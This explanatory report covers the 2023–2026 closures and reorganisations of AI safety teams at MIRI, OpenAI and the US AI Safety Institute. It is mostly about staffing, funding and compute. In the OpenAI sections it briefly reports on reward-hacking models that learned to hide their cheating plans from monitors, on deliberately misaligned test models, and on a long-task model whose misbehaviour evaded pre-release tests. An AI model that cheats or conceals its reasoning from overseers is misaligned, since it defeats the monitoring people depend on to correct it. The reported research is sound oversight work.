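| Researcher | Subject at MIRI | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Logical uncertainty, models of agents | Left to work independently |
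| Abram Demski | Theories of rationality, tiling | Left; planned to continue with grants and donations |
| Sam Eisenstat | Foundations of reasoning and agency | Still on MIRI's staff in August 2026 |
| Benya Fallenstein | Agents that reason about their future selves | Still on MIRI's staff list in spring 2026 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Rational agency, stable decision making | No longer at MIRI by spring 2026; still writes about alignment |

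MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat* still describes him as working on the foundations of reasoning and agency, which is surprising given that Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Eisenstat may have stayed under a different arrangement or left and come back. Such biographies can also be years out of date. In December 2024, half a year after the team ended, the old staff page still listed Garrabrant and Demski.

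A commenter who was advising the departing researchers initially thought the decision was a bad mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the adviser concluded that they would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. Most of them looked likely to get fiscal sponsorship. But they had not agreed on a leader or a common programme, so the adviser expected an umbrella organization for individuals at first, and perhaps a proper team later.

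As independents, the researchers also had to look for their own funding. Demski opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly sums, though he did not expect it to become his main income. The highest pledge he suggested was at first $50 a month. At that rate, an annual salary of $120,000 would have required 200 supporters, and one reader doubted that the community was large enough. Another proposed adding a $10,000 option in case somebody rich wanted to give that much.

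### Two new teams

MIRI had begun hiring for its new purpose before it ended its agent foundations team. In *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, Gretta Duleba introduced herself as head of a communications team that included Bensinger, Colm Ó Riain, Soares and Yudkowsky. She had managed engineers at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor.

Lisa Thiergart founded the technical governance team in February 2024. Its members study how governments could make a halt work, for example how inspectors could tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. That April the team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who had worked on alignment at MIRI since 2022. Stewart, the editor of MIRI's newsletter, wrote that the team aimed to have five to eight people by the end of the year.

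Most of the new staff came from elsewhere. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, David Abecassis had been the lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics before he studied US-China competition. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduced two writers, one with a background in education and the other a former reliability engineer. These hires could not have replaced Garrabrant, who probably would not have wanted their jobs. But some of them were new to full-time AI safety work, so MIRI was adding people to the field while it let others go.

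MIRI also announced in the May newsletter that it had closed the Visible Thoughts Project, which it started in November 2021 to build a new kind of training data that would make AI models show more of their inner workings. MIRI had offered bounties of over $1 million, partly in the hope of finding someone who could run the project with little supervision. It found nobody suitable, and after two and a half years the field had moved on. MIRI said that a shortage of capable managers limited many of its ambitions.

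In December 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI planned to add between two and eight within three months, most of them at salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. MIRI's *Team* shows how far it had got by the spring of 2026:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Leadership, including Soares and Yudkowsky | 5 |
| Communications and outreach | 10 |
| Technical governance | 4 |
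| Other research | 4 |
| Data science | 1 |
| Operations | 2 |
| Total | 26 |

Communications had grown from seven people to 12, counted the same way as in December. Thiergart had left, and the technical governance team was still short of its 2024 target unless the data scientist or one of the other researchers belonged to it. In early 2020 MIRI had expected to have 20 researchers, nearly all of them working on alignment, but six years later probably no more than four did.

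The new teams have produced a lot of work. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025. The governance team drafted an international agreement to halt frontier AI, and in 2026 it had six papers at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. Since spring 2026, the communications staff have also run AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. They hope that readers who come for news about jobs and privacy will also read about extinction.

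The effects of this output are much harder to determine. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but also that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. The members may have credited the book out of politeness, as politicians often do with authors. AI companies and their products were also frightening people at the time, which could have influenced the members too.

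### Spending and runway

MIRI's spending fell before the new strategy and rose after it.

| Year | Spending | Reserves at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7M (peak) | $9.6M (net assets) |
| 2022 | $5.4M (low) | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | $5.6M (projected) | $16M (projected) |
| 2025 | about $7.1M | $10M, before the December fundraiser |
| 2026 | $8M (median projection), possibly over $10M | Not yet known |

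In 2025 MIRI spent 8% less than at its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, and the projection for 2026 is 4% above that peak. But American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the peak was worth about $9.5 million in 2025 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, MIRI's 2025 spending was still roughly a quarter below it.

MIRI has also changed what it spends money on. For 2026, it projects spending $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, and most of the research is on governance.

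MIRI's managers did not know whether their old donors would pay for this. In December 2024 MIRI warned that if fundraising proved harder than before, it would have to change its plans drastically. A year later it set out to raise $6 million, enough to bring its reserves to $16 million, or two years of spending.

The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of about 350 individual donors, 195 had never given to MIRI before, but the 155 who had given before contributed 62% of the donations. Many old supporters had evidently accepted the new strategy. Then in early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI. That makes the runway:

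*($10M + $3.4M + $2.9M + $10M) ÷ $8M a year = $26.3M ÷ $8M a year ≈ 3.3 years*

This calculation assumes that all the money was in the bank on 1 January 2026 and ignores what MIRI has spent since. If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and receives nothing more, it will start 2027 with $18.3 million, enough for 2.3 years at that rate. If it grows quickly and spends $10 million a year, it will start 2027 with $16.3 million, enough for about 1.6 years, which is below its target.

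The calculation also depends on the reserves holding their value. In 2024 MIRI kept most of them in stocks and bonds, and a good year in the markets was one reason it cancelled a planned fundraiser. If two-thirds of the $26.3 million were invested and lost 20% of its value, MIRI would lose $3.5 million, or about five months of runway. Further gifts would extend the runway, but it would be unwise to count on another as large as Moskovitz's, which made up 61% of the new money.

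### A change of purpose at MIRI, a contraction in agent foundations

MIRI contracted mostly in 2021 and 2022, when it scaled back its research and had not yet decided what to replace it with. It ended the agent foundations team later, with little visible effect on its accounts. By 2026 MIRI was growing again and had more communications staff than researchers, so "change of purpose" describes this period more accurately than "contraction".

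The team's closure was a contraction for agent foundations, though almost no one may have left the subject. Garrabrant and Demski both meant to continue, and Eisenstat apparently never stopped, or not for long. The researchers lost an employer that paid them to think about one problem for years without having to justify it in grant applications, which Demski said he would much rather avoid. Fiscal sponsorship would not cover their salaries.

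No outside funder is known to have taken over the whole team's payroll. Any support seems to have gone to individuals. Duleba now needs individual funding too. She left MIRI on good terms around the start of 2026 to do technical alignment research with Wentworth on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to continue.

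## OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment teams, 2023–2026

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to try to solve alignment within four years, and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem. It dissolved the team ten months later. By early 2026 it had also broken up its AGI Readiness and mission alignment teams. Journalists often list the three together as safety teams, although they did quite different work.

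### A plan to automate alignment research

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. Leike said most of his previous team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two leaders warned that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

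They expected existing training methods to fail on such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. A person can check a summary of a newspaper article, but not a million lines of code written by a system that programs far better than they do. If they approve code with a hidden flaw, training makes the system more likely to produce such flaws again.

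Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast computing power to have it do much more of that research than people could. They first needed a way to train it on work that people can't evaluate. One approach was to have AI systems help people find mistakes in other systems' work. Another was to study how a model applies what it learns from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

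The team would then run automated searches on the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the neural network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether these checks caught them, because nobody could trust checks that missed planted faults to find accidental ones.

The obvious worry is that the plan is circular, because a subtly misaligned AI researcher might produce subtly wrong alignment research, and the people who needed its help would struggle to notice. The plan partly avoids this by starting with a roughly human-level system whose work people can still follow. It then depends on each generation of AI being able to check the next, much like the chain of trust that Abram Demski studied at MIRI.

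OpenAI did not promise that its Superalignment plan would succeed. Sutskever and Leike counted convincing other researchers as part of solving the problem, and hoped that if they failed, their findings would at least help people plan. Unlike MIRI's mathematical work, the plan needed computing power at nearly every step.

### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues. They studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They had no superintelligence to test, so they used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the superintelligence.

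They trained the small model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, on correct answers to a task. It then answered new questions, making many mistakes, and they trained GPT-4 on those flawed answers. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. If GPT-4 merely copied its teacher, it would end up no better than the small model. The researchers measured how far it rose above that:

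*share of gap recovered = (GPT-4's score with the weak teacher − teacher's score) ÷ (GPT-4's score with correct answers − teacher's score)*

If the weak teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the teacher's answers scores 75%, then the teacher's training has recovered half of the gap. The typical result on language tasks was about half. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

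The result was encouraging because GPT-4 evidently already had much of the ability it needed, so the weak teacher only had to point it towards the task. But GPT-4 recovered far less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. A superintelligence might also predict human errors so well that it would learn to reproduce them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is too generous in describing the experiment as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, because GPT-4 learned well from a poor teacher but had no aims of its own that conflicted with the teacher's.

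### What 20% meant

OpenAI had pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that much computing power. Its regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, was far smaller, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

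One of those sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible interpretations, which the table applies to a hypothetical company that had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of years 1 to 3 | Units in year 4 | Units due by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | about 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | about 4 |
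| 1% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 17 | less than 1 |

Under the reading of the pledge most generous to the team, Kahn's sources leave little doubt that OpenAI broke it. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI owed the team almost nothing before dissolving it, and could have refused every request for more without technically breaking the pledge. The team's actual allocation isn't public, so it is impossible to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge under the reading in the middle row.

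OpenAI could also count other teams' experiments towards the total, because it had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said that it expected many teams to contribute. The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as OpenAI bought more chips.

Even so, the refusals were just as damaging. OpenAI's public promise of 20% helped it recruit researchers, who could reasonably have expected more than 1% in their first year. The pledge would have been much harder to evade if it had set a yearly amount, named a recipient and required OpenAI to publish what it spent.

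### The team loses its leaders

In November 2023, six months before he resigned, Sutskever voted as a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn, Sutskever never came back to work and played no further part in directing the team.

Kahn's sources considered Sutskever the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the shortages grew worse after the failed dismissal, while one said the team had faced them since the start. Both accounts can be true if the team was short of chips in the autumn and even shorter in the winter, in which case the board crisis doesn't fully explain the broken promise.

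Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

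OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. It said it was folding the work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman and Kahn. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's duties, according to a Verge article that TechYes republished. Schulman left OpenAI less than three months later.

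Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and more emphasis on models then in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. This is a reasonable position, because researchers can observe the faults of an existing model but can only guess at those of a superintelligence. But the Superalignment team was also experimenting on existing models, so a preference for experiments is a poor reason to have denied it chips.

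OpenAI's exit agreements make the early departures harder to interpret. People who left had to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But until then, people who left had a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence in early 2024 is weak evidence that they were content.

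### Did half the safety staff leave?

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Goldman (2024) reported his estimate in *Exodus at OpenAI*, under a headline that nearly half had left, which matches his figures (14 of 30, or 47%).

OpenAI may have lost half its long-term safety staff, but it is wrong to say it lost half of all its safety staff. Kokotajlo counted only people working on the long-term dangers of AI at least as capable as humans. He left out people who made existing products safer, for instance by stopping ChatGPT from helping to write malware. If OpenAI had, hypothetically, another 70 people doing that work, the same 14 departures would have been 14% of its safety staff.

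Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is also approximate. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team in mid-May. Adding Sutskever and Leike makes 27, which leaves room for only three others, and several people outside the team, including Kokotajlo himself, worked on long-term risks. He may have counted only people he considered focused on AGI, or the total may have been somewhat larger than he remembered. If it was 40, 14 departures would be 35%.

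The departures are better documented. Goldman named Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Burns, Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Those ten make up most of the 14 even if Kokotajlo didn't count himself. At 15% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, so the departures far exceeded ordinary turnover whichever base is right.

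Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than leaving in a coordinated walkout. Schulman said he left to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. At least one of the 14 therefore left for reasons unlike Leike's, or chose not to give the same ones in public.

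An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on safety and believed in its scientific approach. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's count or offer another. OpenAI could easily have published its own, so the lack of one slightly strengthens his estimate. But his count of 16 tracked one group of people and would not include anyone OpenAI had hired since. He also told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

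### Where the leavers went

The table follows seven well-known people who left between April 2024 and late 2025.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI might develop |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Anthropic, leading alignment research |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence |
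| John Schulman | Took over Leike's duties | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab from early 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Andrea Vallone | Safety research related to mental health | Anthropic |

OpenAI lost all seven, but the AI safety field clearly kept Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Vallone. Weng mostly left the field for Thinking Machines Lab, a general AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Schulman also mostly left it, after a few months at Anthropic. Sutskever stayed if building a superintelligence that is meant to be safe counts as safety work. The field therefore lost two or three of the seven.

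Famous researchers can choose their next job, so they may have stayed in the field more often than others. But several less famous leavers, including Burns, Kirchner and Uesato, also went to Anthropic and have continued to publish on alignment there. Other AI companies were expanding their safety teams at the time, and researchers with a year of superalignment work were obvious hires.

Researchers who moved to Anthropic regained access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute. Kokotajlo and Brundage gave up both so they could speak freely. The clearest loss was to the safety of OpenAI's own models, because alignment researchers at Anthropic have no say in what OpenAI trains or releases. If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, moving researchers between developers makes one company safer while making the other less safe.

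### AGI Readiness

Brundage led OpenAI's policy research before he led AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests run on it. They published research on how governments might regulate advanced AI, including by controlling the supply of chips.

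The Superalignment researchers had worked on how to make a superintelligence follow human intentions. Brundage's staff studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to manage increasingly capable AI, and he advised the company's executives and board. His job would still have been necessary if the technical problem had been solved, since a company can have a safe way to train a model and neglect to use it.

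He left in October 2024 after more than six years, and gave several reasons. He wanted to publish on more subjects than OpenAI's review process allowed. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication, and had helped write OpenAI's limits, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to sound it, because people reasonably distrust policy proposals from a company that stands to profit from them. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

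Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. Many news reports quoted this, but fewer quoted what he wrote next, that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial and that being unready now was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated his departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. That goes further than anything Brundage wrote, though he may have softened his criticism of colleagues he liked.

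OpenAI split up Brundage's team when he left. Its economists, who had recently been a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The others went to various teams, and Brundage arranged for some projects to move to a mission alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, left later in 2024. In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business. According to NeuronFeed, she said that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, but that the company later became "more like a product-focused organization". She also said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

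Her first remark supports Leike's account. The Bing episode is weaker evidence of decline, because it happened in 2022, before the Superalignment team existed, so OpenAI was already having trouble enforcing its safety reviews. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI. But Musk's complaint was that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, so the verdict isn't evidence either way on whether safety had lost priority.

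### Mission alignment

Altman announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Achiam, became "chief futurist", whose job was to study how AI will change the world. He left OpenAI that summer.

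The mission alignment team worked mainly on keeping OpenAI itself aligned with its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than on aligning AI systems. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission.

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) first described the mission alignment team as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Another version of the article, excerpted by Ftrain, says the team communicated the company's mission. Gizmodo said the team seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it the successor. The team took over some of Brundage's projects, but nothing on record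 suggests that it did the research on controlling superintelligence that Sutskever and Leike had begun.

Counting the mission alignment team as a third dissolved safety team therefore overstates the loss of safety research. Its seven members, who reminded colleagues of the company's purpose, may have influenced the company's decisions, but nobody outside can measure that. The clearer harm is the repeated transfer of projects. AGI Readiness projects had to change hands in late 2024, and any still running had to change hands again 16 months later. At each handover, a new manager could drop a project without anyone announcing it.

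### Lower priority or wider distribution

An article in Lawfare argued that the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI has consistently replied that it moved safety work closer to the people building its models. Both can be true, since a company might spread its safety researchers among other teams in order to give them less money and influence.

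OpenAI's later research shows that some of the Superalignment team's work moved elsewhere in the company. In June 2024, a month after OpenAI dissolved the team, it published a method for finding millions of recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, by a group that included Sutskever, Leike and Wu. Most of that work was already under way when the team ended. A study from March 2025 is better evidence. Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI examined how to monitor models that reason in writing before they answer, and found that a weaker model could often detect from a stronger model's reasoning that it was planning to cheat. Baker and Gao had both worked on the earlier weak-to-strong experiments, which also studied how a weak supervisor can oversee a strong system.

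They also found that a model punished in training for writing down its plans to cheat might keep cheating but stop writing the plans down. The finding gave OpenAI a practical reason to avoid that shortcut in its own training, so at least some long-term alignment research continued and was useful to the company.

OpenAI also formed a safety and security committee in May 2024 to advise on major decisions, and that August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. In April 2026 it launched a fellowship for outside researchers. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover publication and how to settle disputes. If OpenAI follows them,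 outsiders will have access that most nonprofits wanted but could not get in 2023.

The company's organization has been much less stable. Mia Glaese, already head of alignment, took charge of all the safety teams in July 2026 when OpenAI merged them with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics feared that a team reporting to research would find it harder to delay a product. Both effects seem likely, because someone involved from the start can prevent more mistakes but may be less willing to stop a launch their manager wants.

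Later that month OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's subjects among separate leaders, but it denies that it disbanded the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) offered one argument for the change, that staff can file warnings with a central risk team and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may get a fault fixed the same day. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic that February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI that improves itself after about five months in the job.

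Leike told the Financial Times in 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety for the sake of shiny products, similar to his criticism in 2024. By then he had worked for a competitor for two years, so his opinion carries less weight than it did just after he resigned from OpenAI.

Executives outside safety left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same month as the heads of safety and ethics, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. One source called the changes an overdue removal of weak leaders. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cited ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had shifted resources from other long-term, experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. A general shift towards products would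 explain much of what happened to Superalignment, even if OpenAI had no particular hostility to safety.

### Testing before release

The time OpenAI allows for testing shows its priorities more directly than its organization chart does. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Its staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with new models. In a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED, Chen told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly".

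A shorter test can be as good as a longer one. GPT-4o was a smaller step beyond its predecessor than GPT-4 had been, and software can now run many checks that people once did by hand. But more frequent releases leave a team less time to test each model. If 20 testers each work 50 weeks a year, they can give each model 500 weeks of work when the company releases two a year, but only 100 when it releases ten. To examine every model as thoroughly as before, the company would need five times as many testers, or tools that make each tester five times as productive.

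An employee's account of the GPT-4o launch is more worrying than the nine days. The employee told the Washington Post, as The Verge reported, that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If the launch date was already fixed, the testers could report a problem but had little power to act on it, and another month of testing would not have changed that.

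In 2026, OpenAI acted on what its safety staff found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited number of employees use a model built for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. The suspension is good evidence that someone could still stop a model, though the failures also show that the original tests weren't good enough.

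In August, OpenAI said it had paused some development for two weeks because it judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own rules required a pause. This was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). Helen Toner, one of the board members who left after Altman's return, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that what matters is giving safety work enough time, whether companies do so by choice or necessity. Axios noted that nothing guarantees OpenAI will take enough time on later models, given the pressure from competitors.

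The pause is the best evidence against the claim that OpenAI stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. It slowed the company when competition was fierce and a share sale was near. But it addressed a danger that testers could already demonstrate in an existing model, while the Superalignment team's job was to prepare for systems whose faults people might be unable to detect. OpenAI still researches that problem, but since May 2024 no team there has worked solely on it with a deadline and a publicly promised share of the company's computing power.

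### Microsoft and Meta

Two larger companies had broken up responsible AI teams in 2023. Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team that March, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had once had about 30 people, but only about seven remained after a reorganization the previous autumn. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but lost the people who had helped designers apply those rules to products. In November Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. It argued, much as OpenAI later did, for putting safety staff beside engineers. Meta's employees kept their jobs, as most of the Superalignment team did at first. Both the Microsoft and Meta teams dealt mainly with harms from existing products, such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, so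 closing them ended little research on superintelligence.

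## The US AI Safety Institute faces layoffs, departures and two renamings, 2023–2026

OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 under its own rules, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to. The US government had set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test such models from outside the companies. In early 2025, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was about to cripple the institute through layoffs. The layoffs were much smaller than forecast, and the institute continued its work and was renamed twice. Its later problems had more to do with money, leadership and permission to publish.

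### A new unit in an old agency

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), the institute's job was to test advanced AI systems and set standards for them.

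The institute had no power to compel anyone. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to help with its guidelines, while Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not. Unlike a regulator, which can demand a model, the institute had to persuade companies that working with its testers was worth the trouble, so it depended heavily on the quality of its staff.

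In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute recruited some of its staff from the AI safety field. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety. Elizabeth Kelly was the director.

The institute was small, though press reports on the 2025 layoffs did not give its headcount. Part of its funding was a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so it was worth about $5 million a year.

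### Why recent hires were at risk

Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the repeal did not abolish the institute. On the same day, the government's personnel office sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider dismissing probationary employees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

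Probationary employees are mostly people in the first year or two of a federal job, though they can include experienced staff who recently changed agencies or won a promotion. They are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants, which made them an obvious target for an administration that wanted to shrink the workforce quickly.

A young organization has far more of them than an old one. Suppose a unit hires at a steady pace from the day it opens and nobody leaves. Once it is older than the probation period:

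*share of staff on probation = length of probation ÷ age of the unit*

The institute was about 15 months old in February 2025. If probation lasted one year, the formula puts 12 ÷ 15, or 80%, of its staff on probation; if it lasted two years, all of them were. Meyer did report that most of the institute's staff were on probation. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 employees, of whom 497, or about 15%, reportedly faced dismissal. A rule applied equally across the agency could therefore have removed that share of NIST and nearly all of its newest unit, without anyone singling out AI safety.

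The Future of Humanity Institute's short contracts had made it similarly vulnerable to a hiring freeze. In both cases, the terms of employment mattered more than what the researchers had done.

### 497 forecast, 73 dismissed

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of the offices carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories and research. The article said the cuts meant the institute "is gutted".

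Bloomberg reported more cautiously the same day that NIST might dismiss up to about 500 people. It said some had already received verbal notice, but officials hadn't settled the final number. Staff at the institute "could also face cuts", according to the report.

Critics objected to the plan before the cuts took place. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "a gift to China". Meyer also pointed out that the plan fit poorly with testimony three weeks earlier from the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists and told senators he wanted the world to adopt American standards.

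*A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) made the fullest case against the layoffs. The government had struggled for years to hire AI specialists because companies paid them more. A hiring drive under Biden had brought in 250 by October 2024, and Frazier feared that future candidates would hesitate to join an employer that dismissed people so abruptly. He also disputed the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up American AI. NIST carries out policies that others choose, he argued, so cutting it would mostly deprive the administration of people who could carry out its own policies.

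Frazier's point about recruitment holds up, but he overstated the number of AI experts at risk. He described the people about to lose their jobs as 500 AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who earned doctorates in AI in 2022. Most of the posts that Axios listed belonged to semiconductor offices or postdocs, and NIST's postdocs work in many fields, including chemistry and timekeeping. The number of AI experts at risk must have been far lower than 500.

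On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number forecast. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. At most 31 could therefore have worked at the AI Safety Institute, though they could have come from anywhere else in NIST, which employs thousands. If Axios is right, any institute employees who were dismissed had non-technical jobs, such as administration or policy, and the people who tested models kept their jobs.

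Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* gives the same totals but describes the 42 as people hired under CHIPS Act provisions that let NIST recruit scientists and engineers in several critical technologies. If so, some of the 42 could have worked outside the semiconductor offices, and the limit of 31 would be less firm. Neither outlet said how many people the institute lost, and no official count has settled the question.

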